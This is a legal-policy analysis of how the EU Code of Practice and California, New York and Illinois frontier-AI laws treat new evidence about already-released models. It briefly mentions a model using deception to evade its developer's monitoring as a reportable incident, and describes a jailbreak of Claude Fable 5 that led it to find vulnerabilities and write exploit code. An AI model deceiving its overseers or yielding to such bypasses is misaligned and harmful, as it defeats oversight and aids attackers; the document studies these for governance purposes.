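A provider can release a model and keep it on the market only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define measurable tiers, based on capabilities, for the four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must include at least one that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk it identifies, the provider can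 use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The provider must also leave a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, tests that missed some of the model's capabilities, and people getting around the safeguards. The margin should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If a company's last three models all proved more capable than it had measured at release, it should leave a wider margin for the fourth.

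The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure. A single figure would be hard to justify because the gains from larger token budgets varied widely in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues. Without one, though, the company that built the model judges how wrong its own tests might be.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects to this kind of discretion more generally. She argues that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The Code partly addresses her objection by requiring signatories to explain their safety margins to the AI Office, though they do not have to publish the full explanation.

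That explanation goes into the Model Report, the document in which a signatory justifies to the AI Office that a model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must also describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. It might write that its case for release depends on the model scoring below 45% on a set of hacking tasks. If a later test yields 52%, it would struggle to argue that its case is unaffected. But the Code does not require numbers, and a vaguer condition, such as "a significant increase in cyber capability", would leave more room for argument.

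If reassessment shows that the risks have become unacceptable or soon will, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to bring them back to an acceptable level before proceeding. The provider must add safeguards and assess the risks again. Where necessary, it must also restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it.

### When the Model Report needs an update

Measure 7.6 requires a provider to update its Model Report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

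1. One of the conditions that the provider listed under Measure 7.2 has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (such as the tools it can use) have changed or will change materially. This could happen through further training, new tools or more computing time per task.
3. Use of the model, or the way companies build it into other systems, has changed or will change materially.
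4. This model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. They may show that the earlier tests were a poor guide to behaviour outside the laboratory, or they may be material improvements in the best evaluation methods.

The fifth ground is the most important for a capability that testers discover late. It can apply even if the weights, tools and users have not changed since release. It can also apply before anyone tries a new evaluation method on the model, because the list includes improvements in the methods. The provider then has to repeat the full risk assessment, except for any parts that are still appropriate.

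If a model is already in the systemic-risk class and its provider has signed the Code, a surprising test result can require a new risk assessment and an updated report, even if the result would not trigger notification under the Act's classification rules.

The fourth ground also covers incidents involving other companies' models if those models are similar to the provider's own. The Code defines a "similar model" as one that the provider assumes, from the information it has, to be materially similar in capabilities, tendencies and affordances.

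### The six-month update

A provider must also send an updated report at least every six months on each of the most capable models it has on the market. Models are compared only with the provider's own others, so even a provider well behind its rivals must report on its best ones. Each update must include the results of a full risk assessment and a dated changelog explaining what changed and why.

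The provider can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report. It can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the current model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every systemic risk the provider has identified.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to six-monthly reports on whether frameworks were adequate and whether companies followed them. It argued that the reports would take safety researchers away from more useful work and produce redundant documents. The submission, which apparently concerned an earlier draft of the Code, called for updates only after major shifts in a model's risk profile. The final text partly reflects that view, since it requires yearly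 framework reviews and allows exceptions to the six-monthly Model Reports.

One argument for a fixed schedule is that a provider may not notice a major change until it runs a thorough test. A provider that updates its report only when it already has evidence of a change may not look for inconvenient evidence, and a six-month deadline gives it a reason to do so.

OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company has committed to reassess at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. That wording is slightly weaker than Measure 7.6, which requires the update itself unless an exception applies. The difference will be small if OpenAI skips an update only when an exception applies.

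### Deadlines for sending the report

Measure 7.7 requires the provider to give the AI Office access to the original Model Report by the time it releases the model. If the provider updates the report, it must give access to the new version within five business days after the update is "confirmed". Under the Code, an update is confirmed once it has the approvals required by the provider's own procedures, so the five days may begin long after someone at the provider discovers the problem that prompted the update.

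The earlier steps have no fixed time limit, but the provider should complete an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. If the provider deliberately changes the model, for example by training it further, it must finish the assessment and the update before it puts the changed version on the market.

The Code is much more precise about serious incidents. A provider that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send an initial report. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. The Code sets no comparable deadline for a dangerous capability that has not yet caused harm. This is understandable, since a proper evaluation can take weeks, but the Code could have required a short warning to the AI Office in the meantime.

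The Code lets a provider acting in good faith send the Model Report or an update up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify accepting the risks and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape. But the stated purpose of the delay is to "facilitate the placing on the market of a model", so a provider would have a weak case for using it after discovering a danger in a model already on sale.

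### Can the exception for unchanged capabilities miss an old one?

Suppose a new prompting method reveals an ability that earlier tests missed, though nobody has altered the model's weights or tools. Can the provider skip the six-month update by saying that the model's capabilities "have not changed", because the ability was already there?

Measure 7.6 lists changed capabilities and better evaluation methods as separate grounds for an update, which suggests that discovering a capability is different from changing one. On this reading, a model's capabilities are what it could do on release day with the best available elicitation, including anything the testers missed.

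The opposite reading has some support. The Code's glossary describes elicitation as work to "systematically enhance a model's capabilities", so better elicitation might count as a change. Measure 7.6 also treats extra tools and computing time as possible sources of change, and many improvements in elicitation use one or the other. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and an exception for undiscovered dangers would not serve that aim.

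The first reading fits the text better, but the exception removes only the scheduled six-month update. Once the provider knows about the discovery, it must still update the report if the result materially undermines its case for accepting the risks. The fifth ground covers this situation directly.

Reassessment can miss capabilities that nobody has found yet. A full assessment might reveal them, because it requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant malicious users could achieve. But a provider can skip this assessment if it assumes that nothing has changed because the weights are the same, even though the assessment would have tested that assumption. Lighter tests, outside evaluators and monitoring may still find the capabilities, but none is certain to.

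The gap is smaller than it first appears because research moves quickly. Improvements in evaluation methods are themselves a ground for an update, and testers found two much better setups for Sol within a month. A provider that keeps up with research will often have to update its report before the six months are over, whether or not it could use the exception.

It is less clear whether the AI Office would notice a provider that failed to keep up. When the Code came out, its chairs and vice-chairs warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking frontier AI development and working out what it meant for enforcement. Their statement, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, called for a technical foresight unit. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the AI Office has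 since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

### Safe reference models

The Code allows a provider to do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", which is a model with acceptable risks. For example, a provider might compare a small new model with last year's flagship.

A safe reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and had its Model Report received by the AI Office. In both cases, the provider must also know the model in detail and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The reference can be another company's model if the provider has its weights and all the other information needed for a full assessment.

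The new model counts as similarly safe or safer than the reference model if it meets three conditions. First, the provider must not foresee a materially different way for it to cause harm. Second, its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, there must be no known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The provider compares the models separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for biological dangers but not for cyberattacks.

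A model that qualifies for a given risk does not need independent external evaluations for that risk, and its provider does not have to give outside evaluators the access that Measure 3.5 otherwise requires. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, its provider can also skip the six-month updates.

The weakest part of this arrangement is that models from before the Code can serve as references without having gone through its risk assessment. The reasoning is probably that people had already used them without causing unacceptable harm, but past use is weak evidence of what they could do with better tools. Benchmark comparisons can also mislead, because a new model that matches an old one on a quick test may outperform it when users give both more tokens. The Code does require a sufficiently wide safety margin for uncertainty in these comparisons.

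An old model would lose its status as a safe reference if new tests showed that it could help people carry out serious cyberattacks and that its safeguards were inadequate. A provider that had relied on comparison with that model would then have six months to find another reference or complete all the work it had skipped.

The six-month period does not appear to suspend the other duties. The Code's definition of a "similar model" includes safe reference models, so a serious incident involving the reference model is one example of a reason to update the newer model's report too. If the discovery materially undermines the case for the newer model, the provider must update that model's report within a reasonable time, which could be much less than six months.

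### When the security commitment lapses

Commitment 6 requires providers to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, with measures such as encrypted weights and background checks on staff. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model, because a better one is freely available.

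A company may have to protect its model in January but not in June, if another company has released the weights of a better model in between. This is one of the few cases where a provider's duties become lighter because of progress elsewhere in the field. The older model remains in the systemic-risk class, and its provider still has to monitor it and report serious incidents.

The Code does not explain how to compare models that are good at different things. Suppose a downloadable model is better at most tasks, but an older model is better at designing dangerous viruses. Someone who wanted that ability would still have a reason to steal the older model. Since the exemption is meant to avoid pointless security, it makes sense to compare the models on the capabilities that make theft dangerous.

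The security commitment could also apply again if new evidence, such as a test with a better harness, showed that the supposedly inferior model was stronger than every downloadable one. The provider would then have to restore its protections, but these would be of little use if someone had already copied the weights. A cautious provider would therefore keep basic security in place even when the Code does not require it.

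### An example: a new method after four months

Suppose a signatory releases its most capable model on 1 February 2027. The model scores 35% on a set of hacking tasks. The company's next risk tier starts at 60%, and the company keeps a safety margin of 15 points. Its Model Report therefore lists a score of 45% or more as a condition that would undermine the case for release.

Four months later, outside researchers publish a harness that adds about 20 points to the scores of similar models. If the company responds promptly, the following months might look like this:

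| Date in 2027 | What happens | Why it matters under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company releases the model | The AI Office must have access to the Model Report |
| 1 June | The researchers publish their harness | A better evaluation method is a ground for updating the report |
| 8 June | The company tries the harness and gets 52% | The result meets the condition in the report, so the company must reassess the risks and control them |
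| 6 July | The company finishes 20 business days of full evaluations | The Code considers at least this much time appropriate for most evaluations |
| 16 July | Senior staff approve the updated report | The period of five business days begins |
| 23 July | The AI Office gets access to the update | This is the last day of that period |

The AI Office receives the update 52 days after the harness appears, but the Code sets a fixed deadline for only the final week of that period. If senior staff took until September to approve the report, the AI Office would have to argue that the company had not acted within a reasonable time.

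The company should act on the risk before the updated report is ready. The score of 52% is still below the next tier, but it is more than halfway from the original score to that tier and is past the safety margin. On 8 June the company could limit the model's most useful hacking features to vetted customers while it runs the full evaluation. If that did not make the risks acceptable, the company might have to withdraw the model.

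The model's legal status stays the same throughout, because it was already in the class and its training compute has not changed. The company's public statements may also stay the same, including a February system card that gives the score as 35%, because the Code requires a public summary of the updated report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Other laws govern whether the old figure could mislead customers or investors, and the changelog would provide evidence of when the company revised its assessment.

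If the company overlooked the researchers' work, its routine tests with the old harness might still give 35% in July. When the six-month update came due on 1 August, the company could cite the unchanged weights and claim the exception. If it did the full assessment instead, it would have to use state-of-the-art elicitation and would probably find the higher score.

If the company planned to release a more capable model on 20 August, it could skip the update due on 1 August. But it would still have to address the result from 8 June, because the exception does not cover updates that new evidence has already made necessary.

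## When do US state laws look again at a model already released?

California, New York and Illinois require a developer to publish a report on a model when it releases the model, and to review its general safety procedures every year. The developer must act on new evidence about an unchanged model only if the evidence amounts to a reportable incident or the developer's own procedures call for action. US state laws have no equivalent of the EU Code's rule that a company that signs the Code must update its report to the AI Office if a better test exposes a danger in a model already on sale.

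The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares the frontier-model laws of three states, California, New York and Illinois. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Connecticut has a narrower law that protects whistleblowers.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the bill would have required developers to adopt safety procedures before training, be able to shut a model down, undergo yearly audits and report incidents within 72 hours. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom objected that the bill applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk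 settings.

Newsom then convened a working group to propose another approach, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The new law still selects models by size but requires much less of their developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists provisions that legislators cut from the bill, including a power for the Attorney General to adjust the definitions and a duty to report some incidents that had caused no actual harm. Both would have made it easier for the state to respond to new evidence about a released model.

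*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026) describes the approach that survived as one that trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies ways to check their claims. Few of these checks continue after release.

### Which models California covers

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP would be in the EU's systemic-risk class but reach only about a ninth of California's threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reported in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP and that analysts projected about 30 by 2027.

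A model's compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP and later uses another 1.5×10^25 FLOP to train it further. The total is now 1.05×10^26 FLOP, so the updated version is a frontier model although the original was not. The company should probably publish a report when it releases the updated version, since that is the first version the law covers.

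A foundation model meets the definition only if its training compute exceeds the threshold. The definition does not mention test scores, the number of users or a comparison with rival models, and no California official can designate a model that falls below the threshold. A state department must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definition, but until the legislature acts, a very capable model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP stays outside it. In the act's findings, legislators wrote that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

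The duties also depend on the company. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model and has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the safety duties apply only to large developers.

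This wording matters when someone else modifies a model. If a small firm downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power, the total used to train the resulting model still exceeds 10^26 FLOP. But the firm did not use that much itself, so on the more natural reading it is not a frontier developer and owes no report. The original developer owes none either, because it has not released a modified version. The European Commission's one-third rule leaves a similar gap for small modifications, but it makes the modifying company responsible if the modification is large enough. In California, that company would apparently have to use 10^26 FLOP of its own before it became responsible.

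### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

A smaller frontier developer's report only has to give the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions, along with a website and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put all this in a system card.

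The California Legislature did not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A company might use a percentage of additional training compute, for example, or a rise in scores on dangerous tasks. The company must then follow its own rule, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not.

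The Attorney General could also argue that a company's rule for identifying substantially modified versions is too lax. Suppose a company's framework treats a version as substantially modified only if training compute has doubled, and the company releases an update with much stronger hacking skills after adding 20% more compute. The Attorney General could argue that the duty to report applies to every substantially modified version, regardless of the framework's threshold. The company would reply that the legislature told it to decide which versions qualify. The company has the stronger textual argument as long as a reasonable person could defend its rule, but no court has decided the question.

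A smaller frontier developer does not need a framework, so it does not have to publish a rule for deciding what counts as substantial. It also faces no civil penalty under the act, because the penalty section covers only large developers.

A better harness or a larger token budget would rarely count as a modification, because the act requires a report on a version of the model, and these changes leave the weights as they were. A cautious company could write its framework to require a new report when a model gets new tools or more computing time per task, but the act does not require this.

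### What continues after deployment

A large developer must review its frontier AI framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

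The yearly review concerns the company's procedures. A developer could lower its threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities during that review without retesting last year's model against it, unless its framework applied new thresholds to old models. The act ties the review of risk assessments to a decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the developer does not have to make either decision again once the model is on sale.

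Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Employees often keep using a model after its release, so a summary may contain new findings about a model that customers already have. But the requirement does not cover risks from customers' use, so the state may receive less regular information about those. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

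Incident reports are the clearest case in which a later event creates a duty for an unchanged model. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
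- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Of the four kinds of reportable incident, only deception can qualify before anyone is hurt. A laboratory finding that a model is far more dangerous than its developer thought is not covered by any of them. This fits poorly with the legislature's finding that incident reporting should help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models. Under this definition, the government will usually learn of such capabilities from incident reports only after someone has used them to do great harm.

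A large developer can be liable for failing to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

### New York's two versions

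New York came closer than California to requiring developers to take new evidence into account, before its legislature rewrote the law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025, required large developers to review their safety protocols every year "to account for any changes to the capabilities of their frontier models" and to industry best practices. California's law also requires a yearly review, but does not say what the developer must consider.

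The required protocol also had to describe tests of whether a model would become more dangerous if someone modified it, combined it with other software or ran it with more computing power. These are among the main ways a released model can turn out to be more capable than its first tests suggested. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, which would have made it easier to tell whether a different result came from a change in the model or in the test method.

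The strongest provision prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The 2025 text defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as making it available. A company does both every day that it keeps a model on sale, so discovering such a risk after release could apparently have made continued sale unlawful. Using a model is plainly a continuing activity, and the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. These points support that reading, even though the neighbouring duties all apply "before deploying" a model, which suggests a single decision at release.

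Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She wrote in her signing memorandum that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the 2025 provisions and adopts most of California's wording, including the 10^26 threshold, the transparency report, the developer's own rule on substantial modification and the yearly review of the framework. It drops the ban on deployment and the instruction to account for changed capabilities. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

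The rewrite also removed all mention of distillation from the definition. The 2025 text covered a smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs if the computing cost more than $5 million, even if the smaller model's own training used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

New York still differs from California in how it regulates models after release. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They also need the agreement of a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months. That office can write rules, and the New York State Senate expressly allowed it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could therefore require an updated report when new tests contradict an old one, without an amendment to the statute.

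Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years or when the information in it materially changes. The statute doesn't require them to reassess their models for this statement, only to provide names, addresses, owners and contact details. A new discovery about a model would not change these details, so it would not by itself trigger a renewal, although the office could add questions about risk.

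### Illinois, Connecticut and California's auditors

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident are almost identical to California's, as is the event that triggers a transparency report. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York, and renew a disclosure statement every year. They must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format to make claims about models easier to check.

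The main addition is a yearly independent audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, give it the unredacted documents, and publish its report with appropriate redactions. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties and whether its internal controls work. If a company promised to retest its models every six months and did not, an auditor should notice. But the act does not require the auditor to test the model, so an audit could find a company fully compliant even if its procedures never required it to re-examine a model after release.

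The duty to have a framework also begins in 2028, so in 2027 an Illinois developer must publish transparency reports, but the state does not yet require it to have a framework. This will make little practical difference to a company that already has a framework under California law.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Connecticut's 2026 law prohibits frontier developers from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risks and have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. California and Illinois have similar protections. An employee may learn of the danger at any time, so these rules can bring out evidence about an old model even when no report is due, but they do not oblige the company to reassess the model.

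In September 2026 Newsom signed two more California laws, both on AI auditors. As Xinhua describes them, one sets criteria for approving independent verification organisations, and the other creates a public registry of auditors by 2029. SB 53 itself does not require an audit.

### The laws side by side

| | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 | New York's 2025 text, since replaced |
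|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | More than 10^26 FLOP, including the developer's later training | Same test as California | Same test as California | More than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, or distillation from such a model at a cost above $5 million |
| What triggers a new report? | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Same trigger as California | Same trigger as California | No report on each model, but a protocol published before deployment and again after material changes |
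| Does new evidence about an unchanged model trigger anything? | Only an incident report, or whatever the developer's framework promises | As in California, plus any rules the new office adopts | As in California, but framework promises bind only from 2028 | Yearly review of changed capabilities, wider incident reports and a ban on deployment at unreasonable risk |
| Can a model leave coverage? | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure |

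Once a state law covers a model, the model stays covered, because its training compute never falls and none of the laws lets a developer show that its model has become harmless or obsolete. The EU's compute-based classification has the same defect. The consequences are milder in the states, where an old model creates little work for its developer unless there is an incident or the developer modifies the model.

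A developer's legal status can change with its revenue, however. Suppose a developer had revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer in 2028 and needs a framework that applies to all its frontier models, including those it released years earlier. It does not have to add risk summaries to their old transparency reports, because that duty applies only when a model is deployed. If its revenue later falls below $500 million, the extra duties lapse, even though its models are as dangerous as before.

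These laws, then, mostly require developers to revise their safety frameworks and to report on a model at deployment. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found a similar pattern across state bills and international rules. Its list of common measures includes regular updates to the safety framework and a risk assessment that identifies a model's dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't mention repeating that assessment.

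The strongest objection to this reading is that California and New York require a large developer to follow its framework as well as publish it. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor its models after release, repeat its tests when methods improve, or restrict access if a model crosses a threshold, breaking that promise would break the law. For example, OpenAI's six-monthly commitment may also be enforceable in California if its Frontier Governance Framework serves as its framework under SB 53.

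But a company must reassess a released model only to the extent that its own framework promises to. The ten subjects a framework must address don't include reassessing released models, and a company can remove an inconvenient commitment if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Promising more also exposes a company to more lawsuits. The state laws themselves add less pressure to reassess than public criticism, which may discourage companies from weakening their frameworks, or the EU Code, which requires developers that sign it to reassess their models anyway.

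One reason to leave the matter to developers is that scores change with every new harness, so a law requiring a fresh public report each time would produce many reports about small differences. A state could avoid this by borrowing the EU Code's condition that the evidence must materially undermine the case for accepting the risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposed going further by giving the public recourse against companies that release models with unreasonable catastrophic risks, much as New York's original text would have done.

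### An example: a hacking ability found after six months

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a large developer releases a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP. On 1 August, outside researchers publish a harness that lets the model guide a moderately skilled person through an attack on a hospital network. The developer has not changed the weights, and it stated in its February transparency report that the model offers little help with such attacks.

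The model was already covered in all three states, and the discovery does not change that. The discovery does not require a new transparency report, because the model is neither new nor modified. It is also not a critical safety incident, because nobody has yet caused harm with the ability and the model has not deceived its developer.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits what the framework covers. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it is enough that the model gives a person expert-level assistance. For cyberattacks, the model itself must act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so even expert-level help to a human hacker does not qualify.

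A framework that covers only what the law requires could therefore leave out the ability that the researchers found. Companies often cover more than that, as OpenAI does with its own cybersecurity thresholds. If this developer's framework promises to reassess a model when outsiders find a serious new cyber capability, California and New York could probably enforce that promise. The developer might argue that the promise isn't about catastrophic risk and so falls outside the framework the law requires. In Illinois, the question would not arise until 2028.

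The developer must still review its framework each year, but may decide not to update it. If it assesses what the ability means for its internal use of the model and finds a catastrophic risk, it must send the state a summary. Repeating February's reassuring statement in August would also be unwise, because the law bans misleading statements.

What happens next could change the answer:

| Later event | California | New York and Illinois |
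|---|---|---|
| A hacker follows the model's advice and causes $2 billion in property damage | Probably no incident report, because a human directed the attack | Probably no incident report, for the same reason |
| The model carries out such an attack without meaningful human oversight | Incident report within 15 days of discovery | Incident report within 72 hours |
| The developer retrains the model to refuse hacking requests and counts this as a substantial modification | New transparency report when it deploys the new version | New transparency report when it deploys the new version |

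Oddly, under the last row, a developer that finds the danger does not need a new report, but it might need one if it retrains the model to fix it. The developer could avoid the report by limiting access or adding an external filter instead.

New York's 2025 text would have given officials more grounds to act. The annual review would have had to consider changed capabilities, although the developer could have argued that the researchers had only discovered a capability the model already had. If the researchers had also shown that the model's safeguards did not work, this might have been a "critical failure" of technical controls, which the developer would have had to report within 72 hours if it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The definition of critical harm also included aiding and abetting a crime, so it might have covered some help to human hackers. But the model still had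 to act without meaningful human intervention, and a court might have found that a hacker who asked for each piece of advice had intervened.

Connecticut's law would protect certain employees who reported a danger that met the law's own definition of catastrophic risk, but it would not require the developer to do anything about the model.

### Has federal law displaced these rules?

No federal statute has displaced the state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order does not itself repeal any state law. Illinois enacted its law seven months later despite strong opposition from the administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,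 *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In September 2026, Newsom was still urging the federal government to adopt national rules (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

Congress could change this, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. The states have also prepared for federal rules that would operate alongside their own. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules also required independent audits.

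## Has a released model's risk status been revised in practice?

The risk status of a released model has been revised at least once, though not under any of the frontier-model laws. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models three days after their release, and lifted them 18 days later. The European Commission has used its new powers to request information from companies, but these requests do not change a model's legal classification. OpenAI raised its assessment of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability to its "Critical" level, but did so before releasing the model.

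### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. It had not ordered a complete withdrawal, but Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

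The legal basis was export control on national security grounds. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) attributes the order to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export or transfer the models, "including deemed export". A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so an export rule could apply to a foreign national using Claude in California. Anthropic's account does not name the regulation the department relied on.

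This changed the models' legal status after release, but under a law that has no category for dangerous AI models. It did not affect their status under California's act, for instance.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* reports that Anthropic at the time called this a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A jailbreak is a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, and a universal one would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

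Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, even the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, Amazon had found a way around the safeguards but no new dangerous capability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the comparison was a sensible test, because a bypass adds little danger if it gives attackers only what they can already get elsewhere.

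Concern was still reasonable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so Fable 5 was safer than Mythos 5 only as long as its safeguards worked. Someone had found a way around some of those safeguards within days of the launch, and officials could not know how much more of them the next technique would bypass.

### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic reports that it stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic mentions no change to Fable 5's weights.

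According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the company also agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on releases of these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear what had persuaded officials, so it is hard to tell whether the classifier or these promises mattered more.

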